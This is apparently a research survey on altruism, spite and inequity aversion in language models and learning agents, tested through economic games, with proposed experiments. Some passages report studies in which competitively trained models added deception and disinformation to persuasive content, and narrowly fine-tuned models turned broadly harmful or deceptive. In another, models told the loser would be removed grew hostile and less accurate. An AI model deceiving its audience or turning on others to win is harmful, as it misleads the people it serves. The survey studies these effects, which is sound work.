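In the tests, both copies played prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. In the trust games, the first player could invest, and the second then either returned part of the proceeds or kept everything. In the ultimatum games, refusing an unequal split left both players with 10 points.

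The table shows how often the original model and the copy trained to be selfish gave up points as the second player, which a selfish player would never do. The β column gives the weight at which a player would be indifferent between giving up the points and keeping them.

| Choice | Own cost | Effect on other player | β | Original GPT-4o | Selfish training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return money | 30 | +30 | 1 | 86% | 40% |
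| Return money | 40 | +40 | 1 | 88% | 82% |
| Return money | 10 | +50 | 0.20 | 100% | 36% |
| Return money | 20 | +60 | 0.33 | 98% | 82% |
| Refuse 30 of 100 | 20 | −60 | −0.33 | 0% | 4% |
| Refuse 25 of 100 | 15 | −65 | −0.23 | 0% | 76% |
| Refuse 20 of 100 | 10 | −70 | −0.14 | 4% | 86% |
| Refuse 15 of 100 | 5 | −75 | −0.07 | 46% | 100% |

After training for selfishness, the model stopped cooperating altogether as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, but the training did not work in the trust games. The model returned money 82 per cent of the time when this meant giving up 40 points for the other player to gain 40, but only 36 per cent of the time when it meant giving up 10 for the other player to gain 50. No weight above −1 can explain that pattern, even if the model sometimes chooses at random.

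In the ultimatum games, the same training made costly refusals much more common. The model's answers fit a β between about −0.33 and −0.23, so an experimenter who used only these games would conclude that selfish training had produced spite, whereas the trust games alone would suggest a generous but erratic player. The sign of β might change because the other player has just been generous in a trust game and stingy in an ultimatum game. That would not explain why the model returned less money when returning it was cheaper.

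Lu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for disliking being behind, disliking being ahead and following the moral rule. The selfish training examples implied coefficients of zero for both being ahead and the moral rule. After that training, the coefficient on being ahead fell from 0.61 in the original model to 0.22, while the moral coefficient rose from 0.05 to 0.17. In the copy trained on the moral formula, the moral coefficient rose to 0.41, fairly close to the intended 0.5. The researchers treat these numbers as summaries of behaviour, not as the models' true preferences.

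Some of what transferred was clearly a habit. The copy trained to be selfish always cooperated when it moved first in a prisoner's dilemma, even though its stated beliefs about its opponent implied that it would earn more by defecting. In one version, those beliefs implied about 27 points from cooperating and 50 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples contained too many cases in which the first player did best by cooperating.

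They also had the models set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt emphasised competition, the copy trained to be selfish charged the equilibrium price for selfish firms, and the moral copy charged less. Under the moral formula, the moral copy should have charged more, because the formula evaluates a price by what a firm would earn if its rival charged the same, and both firms' profits rise as their prices move towards the monopoly level. The moral copy may have learned to associate a moral role with low prices instead of learning the formula.

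Fine-tuning can install a numerical trade-off more accurately than this, at least when the test resembles the training. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen tolerance for financial risk, and its investment choices closely matched their targets. This makes it plausible that training could also install a β, but those choices affect only the investor's own payoff.

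### From games to other tasks

*Pedagogical Games* reports the broadest transfer from games. A language model trained with moral rewards on games that consisted only of numbers took up to 35 per cent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the training games were repeated public-goods games of suitable difficulty. Training on games in which pairs of players could reward or punish each other's behaviour did not have this effect.

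The training contained no moral language, so the model must have learned something fairly general from the numbers. This could be a concern for what happens to others, a tendency to play a cooperative character, or a tendency to avoid actions that people usually call harmful. To separate these explanations, the experimenters would need to vary how much the model gains and how much the victim loses from each harmful action.

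In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had language model agents play a series of progressively harder games before a public-goods game with punishment, and the agents earned 27.4 per cent less than they did without this preparation. Lower earnings are weak evidence of spite, because agents that expect others to defect will also contribute less, and punishment lowers earnings whether agents punish to deter or to harm.

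### After training on winning

If competitive training produces spite, it might appear in language models that learn by beating copies of themselves. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One network played both sides, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Training also improved skills outside these games. One model's average score on eight reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues compared the model's reasoning in 290 games with that in 46,792 answers to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the answers. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the answers, where doing so is less often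 useful.

Competitive training can therefore teach a model ways of reasoning that it applies elsewhere. Liu and colleagues measured reasoning and the ability to win new games, but not whether the model would give up points to hurt another player. *Stratagem* (2026) builds on the same method and also aims for transferable reasoning.

The negotiation game is the most relevant part of this training because one agreement can leave both sides with more than another, which can't happen in poker or noughts and crosses. Scoring a negotiation as a win or a loss rewards whichever side comes out ahead, even if another agreement would have given both sides more.

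Any test of these models also needs to check that they can play the new game competently, because poor play in a mixed-motive game could easily look like generosity. The model trained only on negotiation, for example, won 1.1 per cent of its games of Pig Dice, a simple gambling game, against models trained on the other two games.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked at whether models trained to compete then behaved in ways that harmed people other than their competitors. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version, in some cases along with the readers' comments.

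The tests used products, candidates and stories that had not appeared in training. With each training method, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. After training on readers' comments, for example, one model put disinformation in 4.8 per cent of its social media posts, up from 1.7 per cent. The exception was disinformation in the other model's posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

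A negative β isn't needed to explain this behaviour. An exaggerated sales pitch may win more customers, so a model that aims only to win has a reason to write one. The competition was also between two drafts by the same model, so no separate competitor lost a payoff. The experiment shows that training on success can make a model more willing to deceive the people it is trying to persuade, but not that the model would accept a smaller audience to leave a competitor with an even smaller one.

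### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. El and Zou cite Betley and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on narrow sets of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive outside the settings they were trained on. Later researchers produced the same effect by adjusting very few of a model's parameters. Training on one kind of contest could therefore, in principle, make a model hostile outside contests.

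But these findings are not evidence of a weight on payoffs. A model that gives dangerous advice normally loses nothing by doing so, and nobody has told it how much the reader will lose. It may have learned to act like a malicious character, who says harmful things because they fit the part. Such a model might also give up some of its own payoff to hurt another player, but testing this requires games in which doing harm lowers the model's payoff by set amounts. A negative β predicts that the model will stop when its own loss is too large for the harm it does, while a malicious role doesn't predict exactly when it will stop.

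### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained agents on competitive payoffs and then offered them a chance to give up some of their own payoff to harm someone, with nothing to gain. Macé and colleagues listed concrete tests for spite among their plans in 2023. Such a test is fairly simple to run with language models.

An experimenter could train three copies of a model on the same trading game, in which some trades benefit both sides. The first copy would be rewarded for its own points, the second for its lead over its partner, and the third for the pair's combined points. The game has to be mixed-motive because zero-sum training would not separate spite from selfishness.

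After training, each copy would choose between 10 points for each player and one of the alternatives below. The other player would have no move, and the two would not meet again.

| Alternative | Model's points | Other player's points | Weight needed to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap harm | 9 | 0 | Below −0.1 |
| Expensive harm | 5 | 0 | Below −0.5 |
| Cheap help | 9 | 20 | Above 0.1 |
| Expensive help | 5 | 20 | Above 0.5 |
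| Waste | 9 | 10 | None |

The players start with equal scores, so a dislike of being behind cannot explain the harm. Retaliation and deterrence cannot explain it either, because the other player has done nothing and will do nothing later. The last row measures mistakes, since no altruism or spite weight makes it worthwhile to lose a point without affecting the other player. The experimenter would also change the order and names of the options to detect the kind of habit that Tennant and colleagues found.

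If the copy trained on its lead gave up a few points to harm the other player more often than the copy trained on its own points did, and rarely chose waste, competitive training would have produced something like spite. If its training reward carried over fully, its β would be −1, and it would also choose the harm that requires giving up more points. If it chose only the first kind of harm, its fitted β would be between −0.5 and −0.1. The copy trained on the total should show the same pattern with help in place of harm, and a positive β.

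Tests of whether altruism or spite carries over from training into new games need to compare copies of the same model, because different models cooperate at very different rates before any such training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent across 25 models.

A copy that chose to harm others might still be trying to win, because it assumes the new task is scored like the old one. The prompt should therefore state that only the model's own points count. The experimenter could also vary what the model believes about the scoring, as Højmark and colleagues did with invented documents. If the harm stopped when the model believed its lead no longer earned a reward, the model would have learned from training what to expect from a grader, rather than a lasting wish for others to do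 badly.

The same test is harder to run on agents that cannot read. An agent trained on one fixed map cannot detect that the payoffs have changed until it has played for a while, and if it keeps learning as it plays, it may lose what it learned in the old game. Its designers would have to display both players' possible payoffs on the screen throughout training and vary them between episodes. They could then stop the learning, show the agent combinations of payoffs it had never seen, and observe its first choice.

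## Giving and spite in language models

Researchers have tested many released language models on the games that economists use with people. Many of these models give away half of a sum when nothing obliges them to, which requires a weight β of at least 1, higher than Levine's formula allows. Others give almost nothing, and some do either, depending on how the prompt describes the game. There is much less evidence that language models will pay to hurt someone who has done nothing to them.

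### Giving away half

A dictator with a linear weight on the other player's payoff gives all or nothing unless exactly indifferent, so one who always gives half must either be indifferent or have a utility that isn't linear. Inequity aversion explains giving half, because each dollar given narrows the gap by two dollars. A dictator whose dislike of being ahead, g, is above 1/2 therefore gives until the payoffs are equal.

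In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave eight models 100 points each to divide with a partner, 100 times per model. They also used two games in which others gain more from giving than the giver loses. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player can give up 100 points to give the partner 200, which requires a β of at least 1/2. Their public-goods game has four players and a pot that doubles, as in Ledyard's example, so contributing requires a β of at least 1/3. The models came in pairs, and the table lists the model that answers directly first, followed by the one that reasons at length before answering.

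| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96% | 93% |

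GPT-4o split the points equally in 99 of its 100 dictator games. DeepSeek-R1's gifts stayed close to 28 points. Neither the linear formula nor inequity aversion predicts this, but a curved function like Andreoni and Miller's could. Imitation could also explain it, since people give about 28 per cent on average in published dictator experiments.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave more than people did in the dictator game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. In their dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing. They adapted their instructions from a human experiment worded to draw out low offers,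 which may be why the model gave so much less than it gave the imaginary partner in Li and Shirado's study.

Polachek and colleagues also compared dictator gifts with ultimatum offers. Because the other player can refuse an ultimatum offer, a proposer has reason to offer at least as much as they would give as a dictator, however generous they are. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Sonnet 4.5 offered less when the other player could refuse. A fixed weight can explain this only if the models expected larger offers to be refused more often. More likely, they did not work out how the power to refuse changes the game.

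### Estimates of inequity aversion

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) fitted the inequity-aversion formula to dictator gifts from open-weight models. Gemma 3 gave nothing every time, so they could not estimate its coefficients. Their estimates of g convert to between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the other nine models, including versions of Mistral, Phi 4 and OLMo 2, and to 0.17 for the ninth, Llama 4 Maverick. Their figure for people is 0.42.

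The gifts are not enough to show that g is above 1, which would mean that a player who is ahead would destroy its own money just to narrow the gap. Let e be the dislike of being behind and r the randomness in the choices. In a game where the two payoffs always have the same sum, the formula's predictions depend only on the two ratios (2g − 1)/r and (1 + 2e)/r, so the gifts cannot determine all three values. For Mistral Small 3.1, the published estimates convert to a g of 1.53, an e of 2.09 and an r of 0.29, but a g of 0.81, an e of 0.28 and an r of 0.09 would predict the same gifts.

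The gifts show that g is above 1/2 for the models that usually give about half. That implies a β above 1 when ahead, and so a stronger dislike of being ahead than the average person's. The gifts show almost nothing about the dislike of being behind, because a dictator falls behind only by giving away more than half, and a selfish dictator would not do that either.

Estimates from the ultimatum game can overstate how much a model dislikes being ahead, because a selfish proposer who fears refusal also makes large offers. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that most of the older models it tested disliked being ahead more than people do, and being behind less. It fitted the formula to what the models did as proposers and responders, and *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise estimates the dislike of being ahead from the average offer.

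### Playing and advising

Cook and colleagues described the dictator game in several ways. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended giving about 1 per cent when asked to advise the dictator, but gave about 44 per cent when asked to play the dictator. The same change of role raised Llama 4 Scout's figure from 1 to about 45 per cent. The payoffs were identical, so the change of role moved the implied β from below 1 to at least 1.

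Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found an even larger change in the ultimatum game. Llama 3.3 had $10 to split with another AI, the responder. It offered nearly all of it when playing for itself, and about 10 per cent when advising a person. A model's generosity when it plays for itself is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a client's money.

Average offers across all of Araujo and Uhlig's conditions ranged from 7.5 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 per cent for Llama 3.2. Neither selfishness nor inequity aversion explains offers above half, because people practically never refuse an even split and a higher offer leaves the proposer with less than the responder. A constant β above 1 would make such offers better than an even split, but the best choice would then always be to offer everything. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful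 and polite has gone too far in some cases. Llama 3.2 is also a very small model, and the answer form asked for one amount to keep and another to distribute, so it may sometimes have confused the two amounts.

The models' explanations show confusion of this kind. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, the recipient could reject the gift, but the dictator then kept the whole pot. Phi 4's explanation for giving 40 per cent was nevertheless that offers of 40 to 50 per cent "are commonly accepted", which is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game but is irrelevant in this one. Gemma 3 also answered as if a rejection would leave it worse off, but reached the opposite conclusion. Cook and colleagues found that disguising the task, for example as a currency exchange, tended to make models keep more.

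### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

In all four pairs of models that Li and Shirado compared, the reasoning model gave less than the other model. They also produced the effect within a single model, GPT-4o, which contributed to the public good 96 per cent of the time when it answered at once but 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by more than half.

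Reasoning models also gave less in the dictator game, which has no strategy to work out, so a better understanding of the games may not explain why they give less. Understanding also helps a player only if it has a goal, and the prompts did not set one. GPT-4o sometimes supplied its own. In one trial, the last of its five planned steps was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

A lower β fits no better. Giving costs the most in the dictator game, so as β falls, an agent should stop giving there first and stop contributing to the public good last. o1 instead gave something away in 84 per cent of its dictator games but contributed to the public good only 20 per cent of the time. In preliminary trials it also cooperated somewhat more when the endowment was larger, though under a linear weight the size of the endowment should make no difference.

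Inequity aversion combined with pessimism about the partner could produce o1's pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can make the payoffs equal only by matching its partner, so it has to keep its points if it expects the partner to do so. If reasoning mainly made models more doubtful about their partners, they would stop cooperating while still sharing as dictators. The same explanation fits DeepSeek-V3, which gave away half as a dictator and almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter could test this by asking the models what they expect their partners to do, or by letting them move second.

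Defecting hurt the reasoning models in the long run. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play a public-goods game for ten rounds without telling them the number of rounds. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 players earned less.

Later results suggest that the effect of reasoning is not general. In Affonso's comparison of models, two ran both with and without a thinking mode. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 to 40 per cent of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. Most of these games were repeated, which can give even a selfish player reasons to cooperate, so the results don't directly contradict Li and Shirado's findings from one-shot games.

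Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, found reasoning models on both sides. They placed 225 agents in nine residential blocks with room for 50 each. An agent has its maximum utility of 1 when its block is exactly half full, and being slightly over half full reduces utility less than being slightly under. If an agent leaves a block of 20 for one of 25, it gains 0.18, while its old and new neighbours lose a total of 1.26. An agent with a β above 1/7 would stay.

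o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put themselves first, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the group. This is the same DeepSeek-R1 that never once cooperated in Li and Shirado's social dilemmas. Here, however, the prompt told agents to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's total. A reasoning model seems to pursue whatever objective it reads into the instructions, and where the instructions leave that open, it often settles on its own points.

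### Paying to punish

Li and Shirado's models could also give up 6 points to deduct 30 from another player, which is worthwhile only if β is below −1/5. In one game, the other player had kept its points after the model gave some away, and in another it had taken points from a third player. The models also stated the lowest ultimatum offer, out of 100, that they would accept. The last column of the table gives the β at which a responder would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting the average of these minimum offers.

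| Model | Punished a partner who gave nothing | Punished a player who took from someone else | Lowest offer accepted | β at that offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 98% | 10 | −0.11 |
| o1 | 4% | 59% | 7 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 9 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74% | 81% | 8 | −0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 95% | 10 | −0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 100% | 22 | −0.28 |

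Most of these models accept offers that many people would refuse. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* reports the same for every model it tested except DeepSeek. Yet most of them readily give up points to punish a player who has behaved badly. Gemini 2.0 Flash always punished, which requires a β below −0.20. A responder with that β would refuse any offer below 17 points, but Gemini would accept any offer above about 9.

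In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the reasoning models gave less and punished less. Both changes look like moves towards a β of zero, whereas a shift towards spite would have increased punishment. In the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, reasoning reduced punishment of a partner who gave nothing but increased punishment in the other two games. All this punishment is a response to how someone has behaved, so it cannot show how a model weighs a stranger's payoff.

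### Developers and generations

Affonso's comparison is the widest, covering 38 games. The models played coordination and strategic reasoning games about equally well, but differed greatly in how often they cooperated in social dilemmas. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, which is near the middle of the models' range.

A model's developer was a better predictor of how often it cooperated than the model's size or whether it reasoned. Four large Claude models, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time. Google's Flash models rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3. OpenAI's mini models fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 39 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and 6 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The much larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, so the fall may be confined to OpenAI's small models.

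These percentages don't translate directly into weights, because most of the games had ten rounds. The last round is more informative because the models knew the game would end there. In the version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the usual thresholds for β therefore apply to that round, 1/4 against an expected defector and 2/3 against an expected cooperator. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. A selfish player protecting its reputation would also cooperate in the earlier rounds.

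Affonso allows that the Claude models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. That would explain cooperation in the early rounds but not in the last, where there are no later rounds to consider. But their cooperation depends heavily on what the opponent has just done, so no single β describes it.

Weights below 1 don't change the best strategies in two-player zero-sum games, which makes the convergence in competitive games less surprising. A Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, does offer a test for spite. A spiteful bidder who expects to lose has a reason to bid more than the object is worth to them, because this raises the winner's price. Affonso's models bid close to what the object was worth to them. This is some evidence against a general wish to harm rivals, though the models may only have been repeating the textbook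 answer.

Comparisons between companies also depend on the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 per cent of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas and 8 per cent of Affonso's cooperation games. Li and Shirado described cooperating as giving points to a partner, while Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters and listed the points. In Affonso's games, the model cooperated only 12.5 per cent of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated, so harsh opponents don't explain the gap. Describing cooperation as giving may call up a norm that a list of payoffs does not. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, likewise found that standard preference tests do not consistently predict how models play social dilemmas.

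The newest models in Affonso's comparison were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and their developers have all released newer models since. Results shifted so much between generations that the older figures are a poor guide to how current models would play.

### Giving up points to lower a rival's score

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct search for spite. Eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, chose among four options that gave points to themselves and a rival model. After choosing, they were told whether they were ahead or behind and could change their choice. They were then told what the rival had supposedly picked and could change their own choice again. The experiment used three payoff tables. Each entry below gives the model's own points first.

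| Option | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 7 | 5 and 7 | 5 and 9 |
| B | 4 and 2 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| C | 1 and −1 | 2 and −2 | 1 and −2 |
| D | −3 and −5 | −1 and −6 | −3 and −4 |
| β needed to prefer B to A | Below −1/5 | Below −1/6 | Below −1/8 |
| β needed to prefer C to B | Below −1 | Below −2/3 | Below −1 |

A selfish model always picks A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 picked B every time in Table 1, giving up one point so that the rival got five fewer, and kept picking it in Table 2. For the other models, Ramamoorthy and colleagues report average envy scores, not how often each model chose each option. Llama 4 Maverick scored high and, in Table 2, moved towards options that took points from its rival, losing more of its own points as it did so. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched between options as the situation changed, and Grok 3 mini mostly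 favoured its own total. Mistral Small 3.2 had the lowest envy scores.

Always choosing B fits a β between −1 and −1/5 in Table 1, about as hostile as Levine's normal and spiteful types. But in all three tables, A is the only option that leaves the model behind its rival, so a dislike of being behind would also lead it to choose B. If the model doesn't mind being ahead, an e of 1/2 is enough to produce that choice in every table. A wish to finish first would lead to B too, since B earns the most points of the options that put the model ahead.

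A preference for finishing first fits the models' choices best. The prompt presented the task as an evaluation alongside a competitor, and the models referred to this competition in their explanations. Claude wrote that B was ethical because both sides gained points, and also that it gave Claude a "competitive edge". GPT-5 mini wrote that A would leave it worse off than the other model.

Options C and D are better evidence of spite, because an agent that was only averse to inequality would not choose them in these tables. In one conversation, Qwen3 moved from A to C after an aggressive move by its rival. Compared with B, option C took three points from each side and left Qwen3's lead unchanged. Choosing C over B requires a β below −1, a wish to retaliate or a mistake. Some choices were mistakes; for example, in one case DeepSeek's model chose D, which gave it −3 points and its rival −4, and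 justified the choice by calling the one-point difference an advantage for the rival.

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires psychologists use to measure envy in people. The models agreed fairly strongly with statements about being bothered when another model did better, and Gemini 2.0 Flash called being surpassed "infuriating". On a different questionnaire, Gemini was the most modest of the eight. These answers provide no evidence of a spite weight, because a model responding to the statements has to speak as somebody who feels envy, and agreeing with them takes no points away from anyone.

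### Telling models to compete

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had groups of models work on a question over several rounds. In one version, they told each model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. The group of four was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

With this prompt, the models boasted more, used more alarmist language and attacked one another more. On persuasive essays, a combined score for these behaviours rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. On questions with a definite answer, the behaviour score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. Adding a judge who commented fairly on the quality of each proposal lowered the essay behaviour score to 0.71.

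Ma and colleagues had told the models to win, so the models' hostility isn't evidence of spite. Insulting a competitor carried no penalty that the experimenters measured, and it is an obvious tactic for winning a judge's vote. The experiment does show that ordinary models become hostile with little prompting, which matters for studies that mention a competitor in passing and then interpret the result as a preference.

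### Features inside a model

We can't tell from a model's choices alone whether its giving comes from something that works like an altruism weight. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while it played the dictator game. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. Each feature is active only some of the time and often corresponds to a recognisable idea.

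The model gave away 46 per cent of the money by default, 49 per cent when the prompt called it a generous decision maker and 22 per cent when the prompt called it a selfish one. Zhang and colleagues selected the 2,048 features, about one in 4,000, whose activity differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. They then kept the prompt fixed and replaced the activity of these features with the values recorded under the opposite prompt. The share given away moved strongly towards the share under the opposite prompt.

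A group of 328 features that were more active in reasoning tasks than in quick judgements accounted for most of the effect. Replacing their activity under the generous prompt lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a difference of 27 points between the two prompts. Doing the same with a random group of equal size, drawn from selected features without a clear link to either kind of task, lowered giving by 0.6 points.

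The researchers also combined the features into a single direction and pushed the model's activity along it, without mentioning generosity or selfishness in the prompt. Pushing one way moved gifts towards an even split, and pushing the other way moved them towards zero. The direction also worked in games that weren't used to find it. In a trust game, pushing one way raised the model's investments from 16 to 43 per cent of the endowment, and pushing the other way lowered them to 3 per cent. The push barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model say larger numbers.

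This is good evidence that one internal direction influences how the model treats others in several games, but the direction does not behave like β. A higher β should make a responder accept lower ultimatum offers, but when Zhang and colleagues pushed the model towards generosity, it demanded higher ones. In the dictator game the push led to an even split, whereas a β above 1 would lead to giving everything away. Both results would fit a direction that represents a norm of fair division. Some of the features support that reading because they make words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, while others do the same for "zero" and "minimal".

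Zhang and colleagues found the features by comparing prompts that contained the words "generous" and "selfish", so the direction may also encode an instruction to play a certain kind of character. Pushing towards generosity increased giving in dictator games, both when each dollar given was worth 25 cents to the recipient and when it was worth four dollars. A more demanding test would vary this exchange rate in small steps while holding the push constant. If the direction set an altruism weight, giving would start at a particular rate, and a stronger push would shift that rate by a predictable amount.

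## Regard that depends on the other player

Some language models share generously with strangers but give up some of their own payoff to punish a player who has behaved badly, which no constant weight can explain. Levine faced the same problem in modeling human players and solved it with the reciprocity parameter λ, which makes a player's weight depend on how kind or spiteful the other player seems. AI agents often treat friendly and hostile partners differently, but even a selfish agent has a reason to do so if it will meet those partners again.

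### A last-round test

An agent has something like λ if it puts more weight on another player's payoff when it believes that player is kind and less when it believes that player is spiteful, even when its choice cannot affect how anyone treats it later. Strategic reciprocity does not meet this last condition, because a selfish agent that plays tit for tat to gain later cooperation has no reason to continue in a known last round.

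Suppose two agents know that the tenth round is the last, and only the first agent moves in it. It can give up 1 point to give its partner 4, give up 1 point to make its partner lose 10, or do nothing. If β is the weight the agent puts on its partner's payoff, helping is worthwhile for the agent when β is above 1/4, and harming is worthwhile when β is below −1/10.

The first agent now has a disposition of 0.2 and a λ of 0.5. If its partner's earlier play suggests a disposition of 0.8, Levine's formula gives a weight of 0.4, so the agent helps its partner. If the partner's disposition seems to be −0.8, the weight is about −0.13, so the agent harms its partner. A selfish agent does neither, even if it repaid every kindness and injury in the first nine rounds.

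| Agent | Last round with a kind partner | Last round with a hostile partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, reciprocates while it pays | Nothing | Nothing |
| Constant β of 0.3 | Helps | Helps |
| Disposition 0.2, λ of 0.5 | Helps | Harms |
| Habit of repaying like with like | Helps | Harms |

An experimenter has to change the amounts to tell the last two agents apart. If giving up a point adds only 2 points to the partner's score, or takes only 5 away, the agent with λ keeps its point, while the agent with the habit gives it up as before.

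The partners' scores should also be equal, because a hostile partner is often ahead, and a dislike of being behind would then be mistaken for λ. Ideally, the agent learns about its partner from how the partner treated somebody else, which rules out personal retaliation.

### Opponent shaping

A selfish agent can also be kind in order to influence what its partner learns. An ordinary learning algorithm treats the partner's current behaviour as fixed. Opponent shaping instead takes account of the partner's next learning step, which depends on what the agent does now. If x stands for the agent's own policy and y for its partner's, the agent adjusts x to increase

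own payoff from x against y + (change in y that x will cause)

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that returns cooperation and punishes defection teaches a learning partner that cooperation earns more. LOLA, the best-known method for shaping a partner's learning in this way, can produce such reciprocity even though the agent's objective gives no weight to the partner's payoff (its built-in β is zero). Once the partner has stopped learning and no further rounds remain, the agent gains nothing by cooperating, although its network may continue to do so.

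### Reciprocity from uncertain relationships

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) gives agents weights on one another's payoffs but leaves them unsure what the weights are. Before each training game, the program divides the agents into random groups, some with only one member. Within each group, it draws random weights for how much each member's payoff counts in each agent's reward, and scales them to add up to 1 for each agent. Payoffs in other groups have zero weight. Each agent sees these weights with random errors, along with an indication of how large its errors are likely to be. One agent may therefore know the weights much more accurately than its partner does.

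In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 4, whatever the partner does, so in a single round it is worthwhile if β is above 1/2. Two agents share a group half of the time, and when they do, the random numbers give an agent a β above 1/2 in three cases out of four. Agents therefore have a direct reason to cooperate in three-eighths of training games.

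An agent that is unsure of its relationship to its partner can learn about it from the partner's behaviour. A partner that cooperates probably shares the agent's group, in which case the agent's own reward probably includes the partner's payoff too, so cooperation is evidence that the agent should care about the partner. This inference resembles λ more closely than tit for tat does, though Levine's players know their own dispositions and are unsure only about other people's.

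Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary game, without shared reward or uncertainty. Agents trained as selfish always defected. Those trained with uncertain relationships cooperated with one another and defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

The uncertainty had to differ between agents. When both agents saw the numbers with the same errors, they never learned to reciprocate and ended up defecting. When the errors differed but were equally large on average, the agents cooperated with each other but often let a partner that always defected exploit them. Watching a partner is most useful when the partner may know something the agent does not.

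The tests removed the shared reward, but the agents still had reason to expect future rounds. In training, each game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Baker stopped the test games after exactly ten rounds, but the agents could not tell when the games would end. If a partner responds to a defection by defecting permanently, a selfish agent gains 2 by defecting and then loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is better whenever the chance of continuing is above 50 per cent. A selfish agent should therefore learn the reciprocity that these agents showed.

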